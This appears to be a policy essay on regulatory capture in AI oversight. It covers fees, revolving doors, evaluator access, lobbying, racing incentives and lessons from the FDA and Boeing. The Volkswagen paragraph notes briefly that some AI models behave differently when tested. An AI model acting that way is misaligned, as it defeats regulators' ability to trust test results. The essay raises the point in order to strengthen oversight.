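American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1992. A company pays one fee when it applies to sell a new drug, whether or not the agency approves the drug, and further fees every year. The application fee rose from $100,000 in 1993 to about $2.4 million in 2016, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a guide for emergency physicians. The company can't choose its reviewer or withhold the fee from a strict one, so the arrangement avoids the main fault of the old Gujarat audits.

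Drug companies gain their influence over the FDA when the agency's fees come up for renewal. Congress must renew the fees every five years, next in September 2027, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates the fees and its own performance targets with the companies. This gives them a regular say in how the agency works, and the agency can't let the talks fail because fees pay for about two-thirds of its work on human drugs. The same guide argues that the fees give Congress less reason to fund the FDA. Congress limited this risk by allowing the agency to collect fees only if public funding stays above a set floor.

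*Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) found that the median review time fell from 26.6 months before the 1992 law to 9.9 months after a further reform in 2012. Congress also created several fast-track routes in those years, so the fees do not explain the whole change. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of reviewers mattered more than whether fees or taxes paid for them.

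The evidence on safety is more worrying, though it concerns the deadlines that came with the fees. The FDA agreed to decide on priority drugs within six months and on most drugs within a year, which Congress later shortened to 10 months. In a 2008 study, Carpenter found that approvals clustered in the two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in this rush were two to three times as likely to leave the market later as those approved at a slower pace, according to the Harvard Gazette (2008).

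FDA officials disputed that study. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, used data from a longer period and again linked these approvals to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They suggest that reviewers under pressure cut short the final discussions about a drug's label and how to manage its risks. People notice a missed deadline immediately, but the harm from a hasty approval may take years to appear.

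Shorter reviews also have benefits. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that faster access to drugs under the fee law saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000. *Special FDA designations for drug development* reports that priority drugs were twice as likely as others to need a label change after approval, but they also gave patients larger health gains.

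An AI regulator could adopt the fees without copying the deadlines exactly. For example, it could publish a target date and let its chief scientist extend a review for a stated reason, such as an unexplained test result. The agency would then have a defensible alternative to rushing a model's approval.

Fees carry an extra danger when only a few companies pay them. If five frontier developers shared the cost equally, a regulator that drove one of them out of the market would lose a fifth of its income. The Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) found that the Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated American savings banks, got 12% to 15% of its revenue from one bank, Washington Mutual. The office's examiners identified hundreds of problems at the bank, but the office took little formal action before the bank collapsed in 2008. A reserve worth two years of spending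 would make an AI regulator less afraid of losing a company's fees.

### Jobs in industry

A tester who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to go easy on its model. But the tester might also impress the developer by finding flaws its staff missed. Studies of other agencies have found both effects.

American patent examiners appear to have favored prospective employers. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them and to other firms they might have wanted to join.

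Ed deHaan and colleagues followed 336 Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers through 284 accounting cases in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). Their results suggest that lawyers with private careers ahead of them generally pursued cases more aggressively, although there were some signs of leniency in Washington. Defence firms want lawyers who have won hard cases, so being tough helps a lawyer's career.

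*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, 2014) used a large collection of CVs to study moves between banking regulators and industry. It found that more regulators left for industry when enforcement was strict, which suggests that banks were hiring people who understood the rules rather than rewarding leniency.

AI testers could have reasons both to be tough on developers and to go easy on them. Developers value people who can break their models, but there are so few frontier developers that a tester who angers one loses a large share of the best-paid jobs.

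People already move between government and AI companies in both directions, though none of the following moves is evidence of favouritism. UK AISI recruited Jade Leung from OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind, and their experience helped it become a respected testing body. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who set up UK AISI as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. The government's appointments watchdog told him not to lobby ministers for two years after leaving office, a period that ended in July 2026.

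The usual safeguard is a waiting period after officials leave the regulator. In the US, a one-year restriction on senior federal officials mainly limits contact with their former agency and doesn't stop them from taking a job in the industry. For many, it applies only above a certain salary. Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao found in *Closing the Revolving Door* (2022) that an unusual number of officials earned just below that level, apparently because they gave up pay to avoid the restriction. Those officials also tended to issue fewer rules, and their rules tended to cost companies less. Officials evidently care about waiting periods, and a rule that depends on salary is easy to get around.

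A stricter ban would make recruitment harder. Using Mukunda's figures of $1.5 million a year in industry and $150,000 a year in government, a researcher gives up $5.4 million over four years of public service. Another year outside the industry at a salary similar to the government one would raise this to $6.75 million. The agency could instead pay people during the waiting period. If 25 of its 100 researchers left each year, paying each $1 million to stay out of the industry for a year would cost $25 million annually.

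Higher salaries at the regulator would narrow the pay gap with industry. There is little direct evidence that they make regulators stricter, but Lucca and colleagues found that more bank regulators left when banks were booming, so higher pay probably helps an agency keep its staff. Keeping staff matters a great deal in AI, because experience of testing one generation of models helps with testing the next.

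### How an honest regulator gets misled

A regulator can reach the wrong answer without anyone bribing or threatening its staff. Suppose a developer gives testers ten days with a model, leaves out the software tools a determined attacker would use, and lends two engineers to explain strange results. Everyone may act in good faith, but the testers will miss anything that takes longer to find or requires tools they don't have.

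AI evaluators already work under conditions like these. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public learns, and sometimes demand results very quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. METR takes no payment from developers for such work, so an evaluator can evidently be funded independently and still need a developer's approval to publish.

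In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised "employee-like" privileges to outside evaluators working inside their companies. This should let evaluators see much more, including how a developer responds to bad results. But Kalkar and colleagues note that disputes over publishing the findings have already arisen, and the companies can still change the terms.

Drug regulation shows why a regulator needs a legal right to information. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared the scientific literature with the FDA's records of 74 trials. Companies had to give the FDA the results of all these trials, and its reviewers judged 51% of them positive. Among the trials published in journals, 94% appeared positive. A doctor who read every published paper would still have thought the drugs worked better than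 they did. An AI regulator that sees only the evaluations a developer chooses to share could be misled in the same way.

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission test a model through an online connection or with the source code, and appoint independent experts to help.

Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, a company that objected to an evaluator's request could offer an alternative before the arbitrator decided. Online platforms have a similar option when researchers request data under the EU's Digital Services Act. To protect trade secrets, evaluators could work in secure environments that restrict copying, and they could lose their licence if they mishandled information.

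The right of access should also cover companies that only supply technology to others. Kalkar and colleagues describe a case in which Michigan's unemployment agency used an algorithmic system from an outside firm. When state auditors asked for data, the agency depended on that firm and failed to provide complete and reliable answers in time. A hospital or bank that builds a service on a frontier model could have the same problem.

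In-house testing lets a regulator check what developers tell it, but the testing requires computers, software and people who can use them. The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests that developers could fund shared testing tools through MLCommons, an AI engineering consortium. This would save public money, but a regulator should be able to modify the tools because a weak tool can make a dangerous model look safe.

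Volkswagen's diesel cars show the limits of laboratory testing. The cars detected the official emissions test and ran more cleanly during it. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference in 2014 by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, where one model emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Some AI models also behave differently when tested, so a regulator would need records of how they behave in ordinary use. Outsiders would also need permission to test released models without losing their accounts.

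Publishing testers' findings makes them harder to suppress. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending the full report to the company and the oversight body, anonymized findings from many evaluations to standards bodies, and a short statement to the public on what the evaluator tested, the result and its limits. Companies might tell a regulator less if they expect it to publish everything, which is another reason to make access compulsory.

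### Lobbying and access to officials

AI companies have expanded their lobbying rapidly. Federal disclosures show that OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, spent more than $26 million in 2025.

Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It chose Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, as an early target. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The industry is divided, but legislators who write AI laws now have to worry about well-funded opponents, and ordinary citizens can't match either side's spending.

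Spending is only a rough measure of influence. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials discuss, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules or none. These are informed opinions, and the experts may have noticed only the more visible forms of influence.

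There is more data on industry influence over older regulators. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters, examined 90 rules on toxic air pollution. Before publishing a draft rule, the Environmental Protection Agency had an average of 84 informal contacts with industry and 0.7 with public interest groups. By the time the public could comment, the agency had probably settled many questions.

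Lobbying may also affect enforcement. Thomas Lambert found in *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (2019) that American regulators were about 45% less likely to take action against banks that lobbied. The lobbying banks were also riskier, so better behavior doesn't explain the difference.

A regulator can publish a register of its meetings with companies and the documents they hand over. This costs little and lets other groups ask for a hearing before the regulator decides. The regulator can also pay outside experts to argue against the industry on technical questions, much as many American states fund advocates for electricity customers. Neither measure covers a company that takes its objections to officials above the regulator. Zuckerberg's objections to the Treasury plan reached the president by telephone, and a register at a new agency would not have recorded that call.

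### A shared way of thinking

Even a well-paid tester with no plans to leave may come to think like the staff of the companies they test. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Some of these supervisors worked inside the banks they oversaw. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Evaluators stationed inside AI companies will face the same social pressure, particularly if they used to work with the people they now examine.

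Moving examiners between companies, or sending a second team, can help limit industry influence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every plant but moves them after at most seven years. Banking offers better evidence, because federal and state examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, found that federal examiners lowered the same banks' ratings about twice as often as state examiners. It found no sign that state examiners were more lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. Concern for the local economy explained more of their leniency.

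The people who grade test results could also work without knowing which company made the model. In a small experiment reported in *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications* (2006), Itiel Dror and colleagues gave five fingerprint experts prints that each expert had previously judged a match. The researchers suggested that the prints came from a famous case of mistaken identity, and four of the five experts changed their answers. Graders may recognise an AI model by its style, so hiding its name would help only partly.

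A regulator can also hire more widely. Kalkar and colleagues want teams to include people who know the settings where AI is used. They also want independent tests of evaluators' skills, like those that forensic laboratories take. A security engineer from a power company might question an assumption that everyone from an AI company accepts. A team with such varied backgrounds takes longer to assemble and may need training before it can test a frontier model.

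### The safeguards ranked by evidence

This ranking reflects how well the evidence supports each safeguard, which is not the same as how much it would achieve in AI.

| Rank | Safeguard | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent assignment, fixed fees and rechecks | A randomised trial with 473 factories | Needs several qualified testers |
| 2 | A legal right to complete information | A comparison of 74 drug trials with published results | Theft of secrets, disputes over access |
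| 3 | Rotation or a second examiner | Banks with alternating examiners | Duplicate work, loss of familiarity |
| 4 | Hiding the company's identity from graders | Small experiments in forensic science | Models may be recognisable |
| 5 | Waiting periods and higher pay | Studies with conflicting results | Fewer recruits or higher spending |
| 6 | Registers of meetings | Evidence of unequal contact, but little on whether registers reduce it | Lobbying may move elsewhere |

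Compulsory fees are missing because the studies of them measure the speed and safety of reviews, and not industry's influence.

Some of these safeguards conflict. A regulator that refused to hire anyone from a frontier developer would remove one source of bias, but it would also exclude most of the people who know how to test a frontier model and so depend on the developers to explain their own systems. A narrower rule would bar testers only from cases involving a former employer and require them to sell any shares in AI companies. If a regulator recruited evenly from five developers, each tester could still work on cases involving the other four.

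Random assignment can also waste expertise. In another Gujarat experiment, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and her colleagues doubled the number of inspections at some plants and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance barely improved, because the board's own inspectors were better at identifying the worst polluters. An AI regulator could let its experts choose which models to examine most closely, then assign qualified testers to them at random.

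Rotation also takes testers away from a developer's systems just as they begin to understand them. The regulator could keep one experienced person on each case and change the rest of the team, but the newcomers might defer to that person. A regulator with a small staff may have to choose between rotating its testers and sending a second team. The second team is probably more useful when a mistaken release can't be undone.

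## What changes when the regulated firms compete

An AI developer that tests its models thoroughly may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, so it has a reason to want a rule that binds both. But it would gain even more from a rule that costs its rivals more than it costs the developer, or from a private exemption. Which of these it pursues depends a good deal on how evenly the regulator enforces the rules.

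### A testing game

Suppose two developers each decide whether to test a new model fully or cut the testing short. The table shows what one of them earns, in illustrative units.

| | Rival tests fully | Rival cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests fully | 3 | 0 |
| Developer cuts testing | 5 | 1 |

Without a rule, each firm earns more by cutting, whatever its rival does, so both cut and each earns 1. Each would accept a rule that bound both, because each would then earn 3. This may be why Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support when Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for a slower pace of development, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*.

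An expected penalty above 2 makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does. A fine of 6 with a one-in-two chance of detection gives an expected penalty of 3. A developer that cuts testing while its rival tests would then expect a payoff of 2, compared with 3 if it tests, so both test.

Now suppose the regulator goes easy on one developer, whose chance of detection falls to one in five. Its expected penalty is only 1.2, so it cuts testing and expects 3.8. Its rival still faces the full penalty, and cutting testing would leave it with −2. The rival therefore keeps testing and earns nothing, so uneven enforcement puts the developer that obeys the rule at a disadvantage.

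That company could complain, and if the regulator then treated both alike, it would earn 3 again. With a complete exemption of its own, it would earn 5, because the favoured developer, which still risks a fine, would lose 0.2 by cutting alongside an exempt rival and so would go back to testing. Asking for an exemption therefore earns the company more on average than complaining, unless the request is less than three-fifths as likely to succeed. Once both companies have complete exemptions, they both cut and earn 1 again.

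Raising the fine above 10 could deter the favoured developer even though the developer's chance of being caught is low. But an agency that avoids inspecting a powerful company seems unlikely to fine it more heavily than anyone else.

### How people and models race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people in a similar position in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front won 100 points, worth £2, but a winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending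 on the group.

Players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe even in the 90% group. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. A player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who always chose Safe would win the whole prize, with a 10% risk of losing it, for an expected score of about 99 points.

From the second round on, the 338 players in the main analysis chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time in the 10% group, 55.8% in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. Before the experiment, the researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60% and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the results supported neither prediction.

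The rival's last move seemed to matter more. After a rival chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high. The researchers looked for this pattern only after their predictions had failed, so it needs confirming in a new experiment. The evidence for the claim in their title is weaker still. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often if both had just played Safe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate was in the opposite direction.

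Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show how much of the unsafe play came from competition. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt other people. If developers behave like these players, though, a regulator may achieve more by stopping the first visible breach than by raising a penalty that is already large.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same game with seven AI models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. They found no common strategy, and adding competitors had no consistent effect. Some models could recall the rules but lost track of the race or miscalculated their payoffs, so their choices are poor evidence of what a company would do.

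Fudenberg and Koh take a mathematical approach. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady speed. If the more capable of their two systems gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. In the simplest case this risk is a constant rate $\lambda$. Let $g$ be the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, $\alpha$ the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and $\beta$ the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. The firms can keep to a safe pace without a regulator when

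$$\lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta),$$

and racing is also stable as long as $\lambda \le (1-g)\alpha$.

With $g = 0.5$, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A risk of 0.6 lies between them, so the firms could end up either racing or pacing themselves. Both would earn more by pacing, but neither can get there by slowing down alone. If safety research sped up to $g = 0.75$, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and racing would no longer be stable at a risk of 0.6.

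A regulator could help most in the middle range, by giving each firm good reason to expect the other to slow down. It could also reveal progress that firms would otherwise hide. Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing is harder to sustain when new capabilities stay secret until deployment, because a firm that breaks the agreement can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Below the lower cutoff, the firms race. They consider only their own lost profits, so they may race even when the risk is far too large for the public.

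A company that slows down alone may achieve little. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modelled a race between three developers, using an illustrative scenario in which full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three slowed to the pace that was best for them jointly, the chance would fall to 6%. If only one did, its rivals would slow somewhat, and the chance would fall to 57%. These figures depend heavily on the scenario, but the reasoning also applies to the White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed. Gan calculates that even if the Accord's audits led every developer to raise the share of its computing used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%.

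### When customers notice the harm

Competition can also make companies spend more on safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studied businesses that build products on the same AI model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs, so it can take business from its rivals. In Tsoy's model, competing firms therefore spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. With five firms selling fairly similar products, a firm can gain about 2.3 times as much from a small reduction in its own costs as the industry as a whole, because part of the firm's gain comes at its rivals' expense.

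The company that supplies the underlying model may spend too little on safety, because its fees capture only part of what that work is worth to the businesses that use the model. Stronger competition can also reduce total safety spending by cutting the profits that pay for it.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly. The result is most convincing for frequent, visible mistakes. A travel agency's customers soon find out when its chatbot gives bad advice, but they can't tell whether the model behind it would help someone make a biological weapon. A regulator with few staff could leave more of the everyday mistakes to competition and liability law and concentrate on dangers that customers never see.

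### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how regulation can be profitable for a company even when the company has to pay for it. A large company that cuts its prices to drive out competitors loses money immediately and may never recover it. If it can raise its competitors' costs instead, they produce less and prices rise, so it can profit immediately, even if no competitor leaves the market. The paper gives mandatory product standards as an example, since a standard may exclude rivals while costing the large company almost nothing.

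The large company gains if the market price rises by more than its own average cost does. Suppose a rule adds 10 cents to its cost of processing a million tokens and 50 cents to its smaller rivals' costs. If the price rises by 30 cents, the large company earns 20 cents more on every million tokens, as long as it sells as many as before. Customers pay more but may get a safer product. Salop and Scheffman accepted that customers could be better off on balance, despite the higher price, if the measure makes them value the product more.

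A steel company used a safety code in much this way. Indian Head made plastic conduit for electrical wiring, and in 1980 it asked the National Fire Protection Association, whose code many American governments adopt as law, to approve its product. Allied Tube, the largest producer of steel conduit, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that competition law applied to this behaviour. The steel companies said that burning plastic gave off toxic smoke, and this concern may have been sincere even though keeping plastic out of the code also protected their sales.

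Many of the costs of AI safety rules are fixed, because a thorough evaluation costs about the same whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the theory of raising rivals' costs has traditionally concentrated on costs that vary with output. A fixed cost doesn't make it more expensive to serve another customer, so it harms competition mainly by keeping small companies out of the market.

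Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion, and half of revenue for one that earns $40 million. Thomas answers that such costs are small compared with the cost of computing for a frontier model. If a start-up spends $500 million on training, compliance adds 4%. This is a good answer for frontier developers, but not for a company that spends $1 million adapting an existing model.

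The largest developers could therefore gain from lowering the membership threshold from $10^{26}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP, which would bring in many more companies. A revenue-based exemption would protect small companies, but a small company can build a dangerous model. The regulator could instead require the same tests for equally capable models and charge fees that rise with revenue. Thomas would also let the supervisor designate individual companies plainly structured to avoid the rules.

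Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are harder to treat fairly. A rule might require developers to monitor every user and switch off a model in an emergency. A developer that has released its model's files can't do this, so competitors that run their models only on their own servers would gain from the rule even if the open model were harmless. But a developer also can't recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous, which is a good reason to test such models more strictly before release. The regulator can limit the unfairness by specifying the result it wants, such as a model that doesn't help beginners make a weapon, and letting developers choose how to achieve it.

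Thomas would make the American companies that deploy foreign open-weight models responsible for their safety. To avoid repeated tests, the supervisor could keep a register of approved models that it had tested at public expense. A company deploying one would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not weakened the model's safeguards. The register would help small companies but give the supervisor a lot of power over which models they could use.

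### Whether rivals expose favours

Some people expect the regulator of a divided industry to be harder to capture, because each company would object to favours for its rivals. Thomas argues that enforcing any standard will always benefit some frontier developer, since each rule costs some companies more than others. But a company can object only to favours it knows about, and it may prefer to ask for the same treatment.

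Boeing and Airbus have dominated commercial aircraft manufacturing for decades, and each has exposed favours that governments gave the other. In 2004 the United States, with Boeing's support, challenged European government loans to Airbus at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The EU responded with a case about American tax breaks and research contracts for Boeing. The WTO eventually found that both sides had given unlawful subsidies. A rival could trace these favours through budgets and tax laws.

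Boeing's 737 MAX had a safety problem that Airbus couldn't see. Airbus announced the fuel-efficient A320neo in December 2010, and in July 2011 American Airlines ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft but put new engines on the 737 instead, because it could deliver that sooner. Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to be able to fly the new version without expensive simulator training. Boeing made avoiding that training a goal of the programme and promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required it, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

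The new engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. During development, Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful. It also asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA group responsible for training didn't know about the more powerful version. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived this group.

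Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the 737 MAX, because American law lets the FAA authorize a manufacturer's staff to check compliance on the agency's behalf. The FAA initially delegated 28 of 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general. The House committee cites a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did such work, in which 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

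After the first crash, in October 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying. A second MAX crashed in March 2019. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the EU soon followed, while the FAA waited until the day after the EU did.

Official inquiries disagreed about how much to blame delegation. The *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The House committee blamed competitive pressure, Boeing's secrecy and the FAA's deference to the company. But a special committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in 2020 that the delegation system was sound and should be improved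 rather than replaced.

Competition with Airbus gave Boeing a reason to hurry and to avoid new training, but it doesn't fully explain what Boeing did, since Airbus faced the same competition without a comparable disaster. Airbus had no access to Boeing's certification files, and manufacturers tend to avoid attacking each other's safety records because frightened passengers may stop flying altogether. AI developers might hold back too, because an alarming discovery about one company's model could bring stricter rules for everyone.

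In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the company employees who do certification work on its behalf, required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical software, and set penalties for managers who interfere with those employees. But in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX during a flight. The next month, an expert review required by Congress found that Boeing's arrangements still left room for retaliation against employees who raised safety concerns. The FAA limited production of the MAX, and in September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some of its own final safety certificates, on alternating weeks.

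### Equal treatment, confidentiality and published waivers

Because favours are so valuable in a competitive industry, an AI regulator needs to show that it treats developers equally. In the testing game, a fine of 6 works only if each developer's chance of detection is above one in three. The regulator could publish how often it inspects each company, how long its testers get with each model, and how many attempts they make. A developer that was tested for ten days could then see that its rival was tested for only two. Equal standards matter more than equal fees, since the same fee is a much heavier burden for a small company.

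Rivalry also makes confidentiality more important. A regulator that tests unreleased models learns things that a competitor would pay a lot to know, such as when a model will launch or how its developer trained it. If developers expect leaks, they will share as little as the law allows. Outside experts who advise on one company's model should therefore not work for another, and the regulator needs to record who opens each file.

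But too much secrecy would hide the progress that rivals need to see to trust one another. The regulator could publish how capable a model is without revealing how its developer got there. Gan finds that developers would slow down to the jointly best pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. In practice, companies would withhold some research, and foreign competitors would read what the others published.

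Waivers should be public and state the rule they relax, the reasons, any conditions and an end date. A competitor in the same position could then ask for the same terms, which Anthropic's rivals could not do after the private letter about Fable 5. Boeing's request to Congress for more time under the 2020 law shows how publicity can help. After December 2022, the law required new aircraft to have a modern system for alerting pilots to faults, and two versions of the MAX were running late. Pilots and victims' families knew about the request and campaigned against it. Congress granted the extension but required Boeing to add safety features to the MAX, including aircraft already in service.

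### Competition between countries

Governments can face the same problem as companies. Each might prefer strict testing everywhere but worry that its own developers will fall behind if another country is lenient, and no court can fine a country for lax testing.

Concern for national competitiveness can weaken a regulator, as British financial regulation shows. The law that gave the Financial Services Authority its powers in 2000 also required it to consider Britain's competitive position. After the 2008 crisis, the authority's chairman, Adair Turner, told Parliament that it had worked under political pressure to regulate lightly. Giving an AI regulator a similar duty would invite developers to argue that every strict decision helps China.

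Competition can also push standards up. David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995) describes how carmakers that had to meet California's strict emission limits came to accept similar limits elsewhere, because they didn't want to build different cars for each market. An AI developer might likewise prefer to do its safety training once. But it can also delay a launch in a strict country or offer a weaker version there, so this pressure works best in large markets that companies can't do without.

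A country can protect its own developers from competitors under more lenient foreign rules by applying the same tests to every model sold there, including foreign ones. Thomas expects this to work better for businesses than for determined individuals, because businesses usually buy through cloud companies that a government can regulate. The tests would not cover models that foreign companies or armies keep for their own use.

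Foreign regulators can also be better monitors than rival companies, because they can demand to see the evidence before they let a product in. European authorities had relied heavily on the FAA's work when they first approved the 737 MAX. After the crashes, they did their own review and flight tests and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, about two months after the FAA. Few AI developers would want to give up the European market, so if a government waived its tests for a domestic company, another country's testers might still find any problems.

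### Joint standards and competition law

Developers that agree among themselves to test more or slow down risk breaking American competition law. Courts are suspicious of agreements between rivals that limit what they produce, and an agreement to delay new models does that. Good intentions are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to weigh that benefit against the loss of competition.

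Agreements on technical standards carry less antitrust risk. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that the authorities weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying joint research and standards work instead of banning it outright. A 2004 law also limits the damages a standards organisation can face if it notifies the government of its work, but the limit doesn't cover the companies that take part.

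A public regulator avoids much of this problem because developers that follow its standard are obeying the law and don't need an agreement with their rivals. The companies may also lobby together for such a rule, since American competition law generally protects genuine attempts to persuade the government. An industry-funded body would need more legal protection, and Thomas proposes that Congress write an exception to competition law for safety coordination.

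The exception would have to be narrow, as a case involving German carmakers shows. From 2009 to 2014, Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen held technical meetings about cleaning the exhaust of diesel cars. The European Commission found that they had used these meetings to agree not to compete on cleaning it better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. In 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

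The European Commission's offer of immunity gave Daimler a reason to report its rivals, a reason Airbus never had. A law on AI safety standards could make a similar offer to the first developer that reports a secret agreement to weaken testing. It could also protect agreements on minimum tests while making it illegal for developers to promise one another not to exceed the minimum.
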